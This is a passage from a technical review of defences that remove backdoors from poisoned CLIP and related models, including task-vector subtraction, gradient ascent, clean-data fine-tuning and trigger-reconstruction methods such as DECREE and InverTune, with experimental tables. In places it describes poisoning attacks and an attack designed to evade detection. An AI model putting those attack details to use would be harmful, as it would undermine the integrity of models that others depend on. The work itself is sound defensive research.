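| Weights trained | Image encoder | Both encoders |
| Forget set | 2,000 images | 1,500 image-caption pairs |
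| Learning rate (AdamW optimizer) | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 6 for CIFAR-100, 10 for ImageNet, 14 for SUN397 | 10 |
| Warm-up | 500 steps | 50 steps |

Anyone who copies the classifier settings should check whether the 500-step warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from zero to its full value of $10^{-5}$, also applies to the forget set. If it does, training ends before the learning rate is halfway there. With 2,000 images and a batch size of 128, an epoch has 16 steps, so even 14 epochs give only 224.

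When the researchers varied the number of triggered examples in the forget set for the BadNets attack, training for one epoch each time, larger sets did not clearly improve the results. Larger sets also meant more training steps per epoch, so neither extra data nor extra training made much difference. The researchers conclude that identifying exactly what the model should unlearn matters more than having a lot of data. A defender's effort is therefore better spent on getting the trigger right than on collecting images.

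### Why strengthening a backdoor reveals its direction

To repair the model, the method first trains it to misbehave more. Training moves the weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss. On the forget set, the loss is low when the model gives the attacker's label to triggered images, so the weights move in a direction that strengthens that response.

The pictures in the forget set have only the trigger and the label in common, so training on each one changes the weights in a slightly different direction. The parts of these changes that depend on the rest of the picture tend to cancel, while the part that depends on the trigger adds up. In the two-weight model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, suppose every triggered input has $x_2=1$, while $x_1$ is $1$ for half of them and $-1$ for the rest. The gradients of the output are then $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and their average is $(0,1)$, which is the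 ideal vector. In practice the cancellation is only partial, because the usual loss gives more weight to examples where the model assigns the label a lower probability.

The existing backdoor helps because the model already has features that respond to the trigger, and strengthening their link to the target label is an easy way to lower the loss further. But when the backdoor is strong, the loss is already low and the gradient is small. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target label, so at $p=0.99$ it is about a hundredth of its maximum size. AdamW offsets much of this because it rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and $\alpha$ can make up for a vector that is too short.

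The shared label is a possible source of error. Training only on examples labeled "orange" can make a model answer "orange" more often whatever the picture shows, and subtracting that bias would make the model less likely to recognize real oranges. Average clean accuracy (CA) would barely fall. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the test images, so getting every orange wrong would lower CA by at most one percentage point. A defender should therefore check accuracy on the target class separately.

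### Results on single-task classifiers

The main test covers three data sets and three attacks on CLIP ViT-B/32, with results averaged over four runs. The fourth column gives the share of fine-tuning's accuracy gain over the original CLIP that remained after the repair.

| Data set | Attack | CA before and after | Fine-tuning gain kept | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 88.77% → 85.61% | 88% | 99.96% → 0.02% |
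| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 88.71% → 85.17% | 87% | 99.98% → 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 88.66% → 87.61% | 96% | 99.72% → 0.04% |
| SUN397 | BadNets | 74.43% → 70.68% | 71% | 91.40% → 1.25% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 74.72% → 73.36% | 90% | 99.92% → 0.00% |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 74.71% → 73.31% | 89% | 99.62% → 0.00% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 67.23% → 63.85% | 56% | 93.56% → 1.96% |
| ImageNet | Blended | 67.50% → 66.06% | 82% | 99.91% → 0.00% |
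| ImageNet | WaNet | 67.64% → 65.77% | 77% | 99.86% → 0.00% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell below 2% every time. Abdelraheem and colleagues report an average loss of about 4% of clean accuracy, but that percentage is again based on total accuracy, including what CLIP had before fine-tuning. The BadNets repair lost nearly half of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added on ImageNet and more than a quarter on SUN397. On CIFAR-100, the loss was three of the 26 points that fine-tuning had added, which is easier to accept.

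Results for BadNets also varied the most between runs. On SUN397 and ImageNet, the remaining ASR had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points over the four runs, which was larger than its mean.

The weakest results came from ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network that had gone through the same kind of image-and-text pre-training as CLIP. Against Blended and WaNet, subtraction cost between 1.7 and 3.7 points of clean accuracy and left almost no backdoor. Against BadNets it did much worse:

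| Data set (ConvNeXt, BadNets) | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.15% | 82.94% | 99.99% | 2.95% |
| ImageNet | 72.83% | 67.50% | 99.94% | 2.56% |
| SUN397 | 76.99% | 67.48% | 99.99% | 5.11% |

The paper summarizes these extra tests as showing an attack success rate below 5% with modest losses of accuracy. SUN397 fits neither part of that summary, since accuracy falls by 9.5 points and the trigger still works on one image in twenty. The paper does not explain why the oldest and simplest attack is the hardest to subtract.

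They also tried a vision transformer pre-trained with DINO, which learns from images without captions. After the model was fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-100 data, subtracting the estimated vector reduced ASR from over 99% to at most 0.11% for all three attacks. Clean accuracy fell more than it did with CLIP, from 78.7% to 73.3% for Blended and from 78.4% to 73.4% for WaNet. The backdoor removal therefore does not depend on CLIP's text training.

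Subtraction worked better on merged models than Abdelraheem and colleagues expected. They thought BadMerging, whose backdoor survives merging, might also resist subtraction because it changes the weights so little. They merged an infected CIFAR-100 model with clean models for other tasks, once by adding up the task vectors and once with TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging. Subtraction reduced the ASR to 0.14% with the first method and 0.05% with TIES, and clean accuracy fell by about half a point in both cases.

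### Comparison with fine-tuning on clean data

Most defences for CLIP fine-tune the suspect model on clean image-caption pairs to try to make it forget the backdoor. CleanCLIP adds a second training goal to CLIP's own, matching each image to a distorted copy of itself and each caption to an altered copy of itself. This is meant to weaken false links between images and text. RoCLIP periodically replaces an image's caption with the most similar caption from a pool.

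Abdelraheem and colleagues compared these defences with their own on CLIP models poisoned through captions. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet and then ASR for the larger model, ViT-L/14.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% / 99.9% | 74.8% / 99.9% | 74.8% / 99.8% | 74.8% / 100.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning, clean data | 69.7% / 58.0% | 69.3% / 14.3% | 70.7% / 37.7% | 71.2% / 93.3% |
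| RoCLIP | 72.1% / 97.6% | 71.2% / 76.7% | 73.9% / 88.8% | 73.6% / 99.3% |
| CleanCLIP | 69.0% / 1.4% | 69.3% / 0.3% | 70.6% / 0.1% | 70.6% / 73.6% |
| Gradient ascent, real trigger | 74.1% / 0.0% | 73.4% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| TBAR, real trigger | 74.2% / 0.1% | 74.3% / 0.2% | 74.1% / 0.2% | 72.7% / 0.1% |

CleanCLIP removed three of the four backdoors but failed against BadCLIP, and it lowered accuracy by four to six points. Subtraction removed all four and lowered accuracy by about two points at most. The gap in accuracy was wider on the smaller ViT-B/32. Against BadNets, CleanCLIP reduced clean accuracy from 61.7% to 51.4% and left an ASR of 4.1%, while subtraction reduced clean accuracy to 59.3% and left an ASR of 0.4%. Against SIG, which uses faint stripes as its trigger, subtraction reduced clean accuracy from 61.4% to 59.0% and ASR from 99.0% to 0.4%.

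Fine-tuning on clean data also reduced accuracy on data sets other than ImageNet. The BadNets-infected ViT-B/32 model scored 63.8% on CIFAR-100 with no training on that data set. It scored 48.4% after CleanCLIP, 40.8% after RoCLIP and 63.9% after subtraction. On SUN397, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 56.5% after CleanCLIP, 58.5% after RoCLIP and 61.5% after subtraction.

Subtraction also takes less compute. CleanCLIP processed a million training examples in ten passes over 100,000 pairs, while TBAR processes 15,000 in ten passes over a forget set of 1,500. TBAR also needs a search for $\alpha$, but that only requires running the model on a validation set of 5,000 images.

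However, subtraction had access to the real trigger, unlike the clean-data defences, so the table mostly shows the benefit of knowing the trigger. The baselines also used a learning rate ten times as high as TBAR's, which may explain part of the forgetting. In another set of experiments, CleanCLIP reduced the accuracy of a BadNets-infected CLIP model by only about 4.5 points.

Those experiments come from Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Perturb and Recover*, who propose a newer defence called PAR. It fine-tunes on 250,000 clean pairs, about 1/1,600 of CLIP's original training data, and minimizes

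$$L_{\text{PAR}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}-L_{\text{pert}}.$$

The first term is CLIP's normal training loss. The second measures how far the model's image and text vectors have moved from those of the poisoned model, so minimizing the total moves them further away. Once the average squared distance passes a threshold, the second term stops having an effect and training only restores the model's normal performance. PAR requires no knowledge of the trigger and also works with synthetic images.

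Singh and colleagues designed it after finding a weakness in CleanCLIP and RoCLIP. Both methods distort training images heavily, and some of the distortions resemble the random noise in the standard BadNets and Blended triggers. Neither method removes a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern of coloured stripes or a text watermark, because the distortions look nothing like these triggers.

| Trigger | ASR before | After RoCLIP | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
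|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, noise patch | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| BadNets, striped patch | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended, noise | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended, text watermark | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

PAR did better than CleanCLIP at nearly the same clean accuracy, but a striped patch still worked on 42% of images. A higher threshold removes that backdoor too, but lowers accuracy further. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested neither PAR nor structured triggers. There is no obvious reason for stripes to defeat subtraction when the trigger is known, because the defender would put the stripes in the forget set, but someone should test this before relying on it.

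### One step of subtraction is one step of gradient ascent

A defender with triggered examples has a more direct option than subtraction: gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss $L$ on the forget set:

$$\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j+\eta\nabla L(\theta_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a single step, this is the same thing as subtracting a vector.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, proved the underlying result. If fine-tuning takes one step of plain gradient descent on all the data at once, the task vector equals the negative gradient times the learning rate. Starting from the backdoored weights $\theta_b$, this gives

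$$\hat\tau=-\eta\nabla L(\theta_b),\qquad \theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau=\theta_b+\alpha\eta\nabla L(\theta_b).$$

The last expression is one step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\alpha\eta$.

Over several steps the two methods part ways, because they measure the gradients in different places. TBAR collects them while the backdoor grows stronger, and ascent collects them while it grows weaker. Let $g$ be the gradient at $\theta_b$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there. After $k$ small steps, with $\alpha=1$, a Taylor expansion gives

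$$\theta_{\text{ascent}}-\theta_{\text{TBAR}}\approx k(k-1)\,\eta^2Hg.$$

The gap is zero for one step and then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues found that adding task vectors differs from training on all the tasks jointly by a curvature term of the same order, $\eta^2$. The exact equality with the gradient does not hold for Adam-type optimizers such as the one in the TBAR experiments, but the reasoning still applies approximately.

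A model with one weight illustrates the gap. Let $s$ be the logit of the attacker's label minus that of the correct label on a triggered image, and let the loss be the usual two-class loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose $s$ starts at 2, which gives the attacker's label a probability of 88%, and the learning rate is 1.

| Steps | Change in $s$ from training the backdoor in deeper | Change in $s$ from gradient ascent |
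|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 10 | +0.83 | −2.46 |
| 20 | +1.29 | −11.57 |

Deeper training slows down by itself because less and less loss remains. The defender gets a vector of moderate length and can choose how much of it to subtract. After 20 steps, $\alpha\approx1.6$ would bring the lead of the attacker's label to zero. Ascent, by contrast, speeds up as the backdoor weakens and continues at full speed long after the attacker's label has lost its lead. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real classifiers: the loss that ascent maximizes has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point.

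In a real network, the direction can also change during training, but perhaps not by much at first. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on seven image tasks, the gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first epoch. This only indirectly supports keeping the training short, because their models were learning new tasks, whereas TBAR continues training on a behaviour the model already has.

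### Where ascent wins and where it collapses

On poisoned CLIP models, subtraction did not consistently remove backdoors better than ascent. On ViT-L/14, ascent left an ASR of at most 0.02% for all four attacks, slightly lower than subtraction, and clean accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. Against BadCLIP, ascent was better on both measures. On ViT-B/32, ascent left an ASR of 8.0% for BadNets, compared with 0.4% for subtraction, but both methods brought ASR below 0.5% for Blended, WaNet and SIG.

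Ascent goes wrong more easily than subtraction. Abdelraheem and colleagues ran both methods for increasing numbers of epochs. One or two epochs of ascent could match subtraction, but further epochs often sharply reduced clean accuracy. Subtraction gave steady results however long the copy had trained. They attribute this to the vector's fixed direction, which prevents large, arbitrary changes to the weights.

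Part of this has a simpler explanation. TBAR searches for the best $\alpha$, so a vector that is too long does no harm, while ascent was judged on the model from its last step. A fair comparison would also let the defender choose how far to move towards the model that ascent produces. Until somebody runs that comparison, the case for subtraction over ascent is that subtraction is easier to control.

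*UPGP* (2026) tries to make the unlearning step safer by removing the part of the unlearning gradient that would affect normal samples. It reports that ASR fell by an average of 96 points across six attack scenarios and two architectures, with performance on the main task intact.

### A low ASR can hide a new backdoor

Ascent trains the model away from the attacker's label on triggered inputs, but not towards the correct label. Zhao and colleagues showed that this can move the backdoor to another label instead of removing it, which they call trigger shifting. They proved this for classifiers with two classes, where pushing an input away from one label is the same as pushing it towards the other. For example, a film-review classifier that labelled every triggered review positive may start labelling them all negative. With more classes, the probability spreads over the remaining labels, and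 one of them tends to dominate. Their remedy is a penalty that weakens the ascent as it takes effect. They tested it on BERT, DistilBERT and Llama2-7B.

Since one step of subtraction equals one step of ascent, subtraction could presumably also shift a trigger to a different label, especially when $\alpha$ is too large. ASR would not detect this shift because it counts only the attacker's original label. Abdelraheem and colleagues report clean accuracy and ASR, but not how often the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. A defender who knows the trigger can easily measure this by adding it to test images from every class and comparing the model's predictions with the true labels.

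Training on triggered images with their correct labels tells the model what to answer, but *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that this kind of repair can leave other patterns able to activate the backdoor. Even after the researchers searched for such patterns and trained on those with correct labels, ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended.

### Why earlier work found that unlearning fails

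Both methods succeeded on CLIP, but *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that several unlearning methods failed to match retraining without the poison, even with the full set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. Gradient ascent removed some of the poison from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, but accuracy fell by well over 10%. When the poison was designed to lower overall accuracy, gradient ascent left the classifier with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing among the dataset's ten classes.

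Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference, because weight disentanglement emerges in large models with a lot of pre-training. That fits the result for ResNet-18, which Pawelczyk and colleagues trained from scratch, but it fits their language experiment less well. They poisoned a pre-trained GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, more than CLIP ViT-B/32 has, so that it gave a wrong answer about film reviews containing the word "Disney". This is close to an ordinary backdoor, and none of the methods they tried removed it, including ascent, though they did not try subtraction.

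Their targeted attack on images has no trigger. It alters training pictures slightly so that the model misclassifies particular test pictures. A defender therefore cannot build a forget set by stamping a trigger onto new images, and results on this kind of poison are weak evidence about BadNets or WaNet.

One explanation Pawelczyk and colleagues give for the failures supports using triggered examples. In a simple linear regression, the weight change needed to undo the poison was nearly orthogonal to the gradients on clean data, so training on clean examples barely moves the weights in the needed direction, however long it continues. If backdoors in CLIP behave the same way, the separation that makes subtraction safe also makes fine-tuning on clean data slow. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that a repair has to use the poisoned examples, but they warn that gradient ascent on them can damage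 the model. TBAR uses such examples but does not perform gradient ascent on them.

A repair may not need all the poisoned examples, either. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed BadNets poisoning with only 10% of them. The method shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the known bad examples. The paper also reports that retraining fails even after finding and deleting 80% of the manipulated data, because the rest is enough to teach the bad behaviour again.

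## Reconstructing an unknown trigger first

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot use it to build a forget set. Abdelraheem and colleagues instead reconstruct a substitute, called a proxy trigger, from the suspect model. They stamp the proxy trigger on clean images, then estimate and subtract a vector as before.

### Finding a pattern that makes all images look alike

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the reconstruction method, DECREE. Older detectors check each of a classifier's labels for a small pattern that pushes every image towards that label. An image encoder like CLIP's has no fixed list of labels, so DECREE instead looks for a side effect of the backdoor. A backdoored encoder turns all triggered images into nearly the same vector. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between random images' vectors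 from 0.24 to 0.99 in one small backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect. It optimizes a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose entries between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t,$$

$$\min_{m,t}\lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{such that the average of }\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)\text{ exceeds }0.99,$$

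where $E$ is the encoder and $x_p$ and $x_q$ are any two images in the batch. The model's weights stay fixed, so the search is fast. It took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

A small pattern that satisfies the condition is evidence of a backdoor, because a large enough pattern would satisfy it on any model by covering up whatever made the images different. Feng and colleagues divide the size of the mask by the largest possible input and treat an encoder as backdoored if the result is below 10%. With this rule they missed 3 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The images used for the search need not come from the encoder's own training data.

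Abdelraheem and colleagues ran DECREE on their poisoned CLIP models and on the original CLIP:

| Model | Pattern size, ViT-B/32 | Pattern size, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 14.74% | 30.08% |
| BadNets | 2.12% | 1.94% |
| Blended | 4.45% | 3.55% |
| WaNet | 9.23% | 4.39% |

They describe the patterns from backdoored models as an order of magnitude smaller than those from clean ones. That is roughly right for most of the table, but the pattern for WaNet on ViT-B/32 was only 37% smaller than on the original CLIP and was just under the 10% threshold.

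### From the pattern to a repaired model

DECREE produces a pattern but no label, and the forget set needs both. Abdelraheem and colleagues stamp the pattern on clean images and take whichever of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the suspect model predicts as the attacker's target. They then pair the stamped images with captions such as "a photo of a banana", train a copy of the model on the pairs and subtract the resulting vector. They keep raising $\alpha$ for a while after the pattern stops triggering the backdoor, as long as clean accuracy (CA) stays above 90% of its starting value for ViT-B/32, or 98% for ViT-L/14.

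The table gives CA on ImageNet and then attack success rate (ASR), always measured with the real trigger.

| Model and attack | Before repair | Subtraction, real trigger | Subtraction, proxy | Gradient ascent, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNets | 61.7% / 84.5% | 59.3% / 0.4% | 60.3% / 0.3% | 60.4% / 8.3% |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.4% / 99.7% | 60.5% / 0.1% | 55.6% / 0.9% | 56.9% / 76.4% |
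| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.3% / 93.1% | 60.1% / 0.1% | 56.9% / 0.6% | 60.2% / 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32, SIG | 61.4% / 99.0% | 59.0% / 0.4% | 55.4% / 5.4% | 56.5% / 3.0% |
| ViT-L/14, BadNets | 74.9% / 99.9% | 74.2% / 0.1% | 74.3% / 15.3% | 74.4% / 49.3% |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.8% / 99.9% | 74.3% / 0.2% | 73.7% / 1.2% | 74.8% / 99.9% |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.8% / 99.8% | 74.1% / 0.2% | 74.4% / 0.0% | 74.1% / 0.0% |

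Subtraction with a proxy removed most of these backdoors almost completely. On ViT-B/32, it often reduced accuracy more than subtraction with the real trigger did. For Blended, accuracy fell by about six points with the proxy and one with the real trigger. Accuracy ended close to the 90% floor for both Blended and SIG, so the search for $\alpha$ probably stopped because it had reached that limit.

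The clear failure is BadNets on ViT-L/14, where the trigger still worked on 15.28% of images. After CleanCLIP, which needs no trigger, it worked on only 1.38% for the same model, although CleanCLIP lowered accuracy by about five points more. The defender would have had no warning that the pattern was a poor proxy for removing the backdoor. Accuracy had barely fallen, and DECREE had detected the backdoor very clearly, because the pattern was the smallest in the experiment relative to the one from the original CLIP.

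Abdelraheem and colleagues did not attempt the repair on BadCLIP, because earlier work had reported that DECREE does not detect this attack. This omission matters because BadCLIP also survived fine-tuning on clean data. Feng and colleagues had already found that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole image. They also designed an attack to evade it by training the encoder to keep triggered images apart from one another. The smallest pattern then measured 14%, above the threshold, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

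Switching to proxies hurt gradient ascent more than subtraction. Ascent left an ASR of at least 8% in five of the seven cases, and on ViT-L/14 it had no effect on Blended. Abdelraheem and colleagues again attribute subtraction's advantage to the vector's fixed direction. The exception is SIG, where ascent did slightly better than subtraction on both measures.

### The SIG case: "television" or "banana"?

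The procedure identified the wrong target label for the SIG attack, whose target was "banana". It takes the class predicted on the reconstructed pattern as the target, but that pattern made both the backdoored model and the original CLIP predict "television".

Abdelraheem and colleagues recovered the real target from the shift in logits, the raw scores a model gives to each class before it picks one. In terms of averages over the stamped images $\tilde x$, their test amounts to

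$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{E}\big[z_c(\tilde x;\theta_b)-z_c(\tilde x;\theta_{\text{pre}})\big],$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the original ones. "Television" scores high in both models, so most of its score cancels. That leaves "banana" with the largest shift, although it was not the top answer in either model. The same test also gave the right label in all their other experiments.

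With "banana" as the label, subtraction left an ASR of 5.4% and a clean accuracy of 55.4%. CleanCLIP left almost the same ASR, 5.5%, but only 51.1% accuracy. The pattern did not make the model answer "banana" even before subtraction, so the defender could not have used the proxy's own success rate to decide when to stop subtracting.

The logit test needs a clean reference model. For a fine-tuned CLIP, the defender can download the original, but for a model that the attacker trained from scratch, the defender may have no reference. Even with a reference, the test is useful only if the suspect model has learned something that the original cannot do, since otherwise the defender could use the original instead. In this experiment, the original CLIP had no backdoor and scored 63.3% on ImageNet, eight points more than the repaired model.

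### Newer ways to reconstruct a trigger

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, a method presented at a security conference in February 2026, find the target label without a reference model. They first optimize a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, whatever the wrong answer. The backdoor has made one wrong answer unusually easy to reach, so the perturbation tends to lead there. The target is the class whose share of predictions rises most when they add the perturbation:

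$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big).$$

Both terms come from the suspect model. On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder and the target "mushroom", the method identified the target label correctly for all six attacks tested. For BadCLIP, the share of "mushroom" rose by 97 percentage points. For SIG, it rose by 37 points, and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, had the next largest rise at 18 points. The margin was narrowest for WaNet, where "mushroom" rose by 26.4 points and "agaric" by 26.0.

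Once they know the target label, Sun and colleagues optimize a mask and a pattern as DECREE does, but with a different goal. They want the stamped image to match the text for the target label, while keeping the mask small and changing the image's appearance and vector as little as possible. The reconstructed triggers worked nearly as well as the real ones. For BadCLIP, which DECREE misses, the reconstructed trigger succeeded on 89.7% of images and the real trigger on 98.4%.

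Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, go back to testing every label. They designed their detector for CLIP models whose encoders stay frozen while a small added network learns to adjust the text prompt to each image. For each candidate class $c$, they optimize a faint perturbation $\delta$ over the whole image, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255, to maximize the average margin

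$$l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}l_k(x+\delta),$$

where $l_k$ is the score for class $k$. A backdoored class stands out because the perturbation succeeds on many images and the optimization is easy. The method needs only 1,000 unlabelled images, and it judged 47 of 50 models correctly. It also worked in a smaller test with Blended-style backdoors in the image encoder itself, which is closer to the models that Abdelraheem and colleagues repaired.

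The search takes longer as the list of labels grows. Checking 50 candidate classes took just under an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take most of a day. In the experiments, the 50 candidates always included the real target. The experiments also tested an attack called BadCLIP, but the good results against it do not apply to the optimized patch that DECREE misses, which is a different attack.

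Both methods could supply a pattern and a label for a forget set, but neither paper combines them with subtraction. Sun and colleagues find the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger and train them to behave as they do on clean images. Jindal and colleagues fine-tune the model on images that carry the perturbation and their correct labels, which lowered average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%. DECREE is the only reconstruction method that Abdelraheem and colleagues pair with subtraction. Using the InverTune reconstruction instead would be a natural next experiment, especially for BadCLIP, since subtraction removes that backdoor when the trigger is known.

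### Which errors in the proxy matter

A first-order calculation shows what a proxy has to get right. Let $s$ be the lead of the attacker's label over the other labels, and let $g_{\text{proxy}}$, $g_{\text{real}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ be the average gradients of $s$ on images with the proxy, images with the real trigger and clean images. One small training step on the proxy images gives a vector roughly proportional to $g_{\text{proxy}}$. Subtracting it changes $s$ by an amount proportional to

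$$-\alpha\,g_{\text{real}}\cdot g_{\text{proxy}}\ \text{ on real triggered images,}\qquad -\alpha\,g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{proxy}}\ \text{ on clean ones.}$$

The first product should be large and the second small. The proxy has to act on the model through the same weights as the trigger, but it doesn't have to look like the trigger. If it acts through those weights only weakly, a larger $\alpha$ can compensate, provided that $g_{\text{proxy}}$ barely overlaps with $g_{\text{clean}}$.

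The results with DECREE fit this account. A mask and a pattern cannot reproduce WaNet's warp, yet subtraction removed the WaNet backdoor from both models. Even for BadNets, the reconstructed pattern was at least four times as large as the real patch, which covers about 0.5% of the image.

Position and size also mattered little in an experiment by Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*. They poisoned CLIP with BadCLIP, using a 16-pixel-wide patch in the bottom right corner. Then, without using the trigger or the target, they optimized a 32-pixel-wide patch in the centre to change each image's vector as much as possible. The probability of the real target still rose more than that of any other class, although only by 3.4 percentage points.

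Whether the pattern was local or covered the whole image mattered much more. A faint perturbation over the whole image raised the probability of the BadCLIP target by only 0.1 points. The results were reversed for BadVision, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image. There, the image-wide perturbation raised the target's probability by 30.6 points, while the patch hardly raised it.

This kind of mismatch is dangerous mainly because it can make the defense identify the wrong target label. Wang and colleagues replaced the patch in a BadCLIP attack with an image-wide trigger and ran InverTune, which uses a local patch to find the target. InverTune chose "screen" instead of "banana", and the attack success rate after the repair was still 72.6%. When they supplied the right label and changed nothing else, it fell to 3.5%. Clean accuracy was 54.59% both times, so a defender could not have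 detected the mistake from it.

Sun and colleagues tested wrong labels directly, on a BadCLIP model whose real target was "mushroom":

| Label used for the repair | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 55.3% | 0.5% |
| Agaric | 55.7% | 1.0% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| Cardigan | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| Bee | 56.5% | 78.9% |

Only labels closely related to the right one were good enough. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the worse labels, so choosing the repair by clean accuracy would have selected the worst one. These results are consistent with Abdelraheem and colleagues moving a vector from a model with the target "orange" to one with the target "river", because they had estimated that vector with the real trigger and the first model's correct label.

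A proxy can also be too generic. When Sun and colleagues tuned the BadCLIP model on the universal perturbation instead of the reconstructed trigger, ASR stayed at 54.3%. Tuning on perturbations aimed at the correct label but made separately for each image gave an ASR of 33.4%, and tuning on the reconstructed trigger reduced it to 0.5%. The repair also worked with an imperfect reconstruction. Against an attack designed to resist reconstruction, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.5% of images, but the repair still reduced ASR to 0.01%.

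These experiments tested the activation repair, so they are only indirect evidence about subtraction. They suggest that a defender should put more effort into confirming the target label than refining the pattern. Reconstruction may also be less reliable than the original results imply. When Wang and colleagues reran InverTune on ViT-B/32, the remaining ASR was 4.7% for BadCLIP, 9.9% for SIG and 55.7% for BadVision.

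Their own method, GARD, does not reconstruct the trigger. At each training step it creates a new image-wide perturbation and a new patch that move the image's vector as far as possible, then trains the model to move the vector back. This brought ASR below 1% for all six attacks on both CLIP models tested, including BadCLIP. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 2.5 points, less than with most of the proxy subtractions on that model. However, GARD has an advantage in that comparison because it trains on 20,000 labelled ImageNet images. When Wang and colleagues tested it on matching images to captions, accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points. GARD also depends on the training images being clean. Including a single image with the BadCLIP trigger and the target label among the 20,000 raised the remaining ASR from 0.8% to 19%, and including two raised it to 69%.

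## Subtracting a backdoor the defender planted

A defender who has neither the trigger nor a good reconstruction of it can still plant their own backdoor and compute its vector from the weights before and after planting. Subtracting that vector from a suspect model helps only if the unknown backdoor changed the weights in a similar way. It might have, because every backdoor has to make a small cue override the rest of the input, and the easiest way for a pre-trained model to learn that may not depend much on the cue.

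### How similar are backdoor vectors?

Pawlak and colleagues trained many backdoored versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, subtracted the weights of clean models fine-tuned on the same task, and compared the resulting backdoor vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The ImageNet100 and TinyImageNet100 data sets have 100 classes each.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
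|---|---|---|---|
| Two BadMerging vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Two BadNets vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One BadMerging, one BadNets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Two ordinary task vectors, same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

BadMerging vectors resemble one another more than the task vectors of two models trained for the same task do. A BadMerging vector also resembles a BadNets vector more than two BadNets vectors resemble each other. This is odd, and it is encouraging for a defender who wants to use a simple backdoor to remove a sophisticated one.

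These figures need a baseline, however. Two vectors computed with the same clean model have that model's random training noise in common. Suppose the backdoors themselves contributed nothing, so that the vectors were just $n_1-n_0$ and $n_2-n_0$, where $n_0$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are unrelated noise vectors of equal length. Their cosine similarity would be

$$\frac{(n_1-n_0)\cdot(n_2-n_0)}{\lVert n_1-n_0\rVert\,\lVert n_2-n_0\rVert}=\frac{\lVert n_0\rVert^2}{2\lVert n_0\rVert^2}=0.5.$$

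If the vectors used separate clean models, the baseline would be zero. The BadMerging similarities are above both baselines, but the BadNets similarities would be unremarkable if the vectors shared a clean model.

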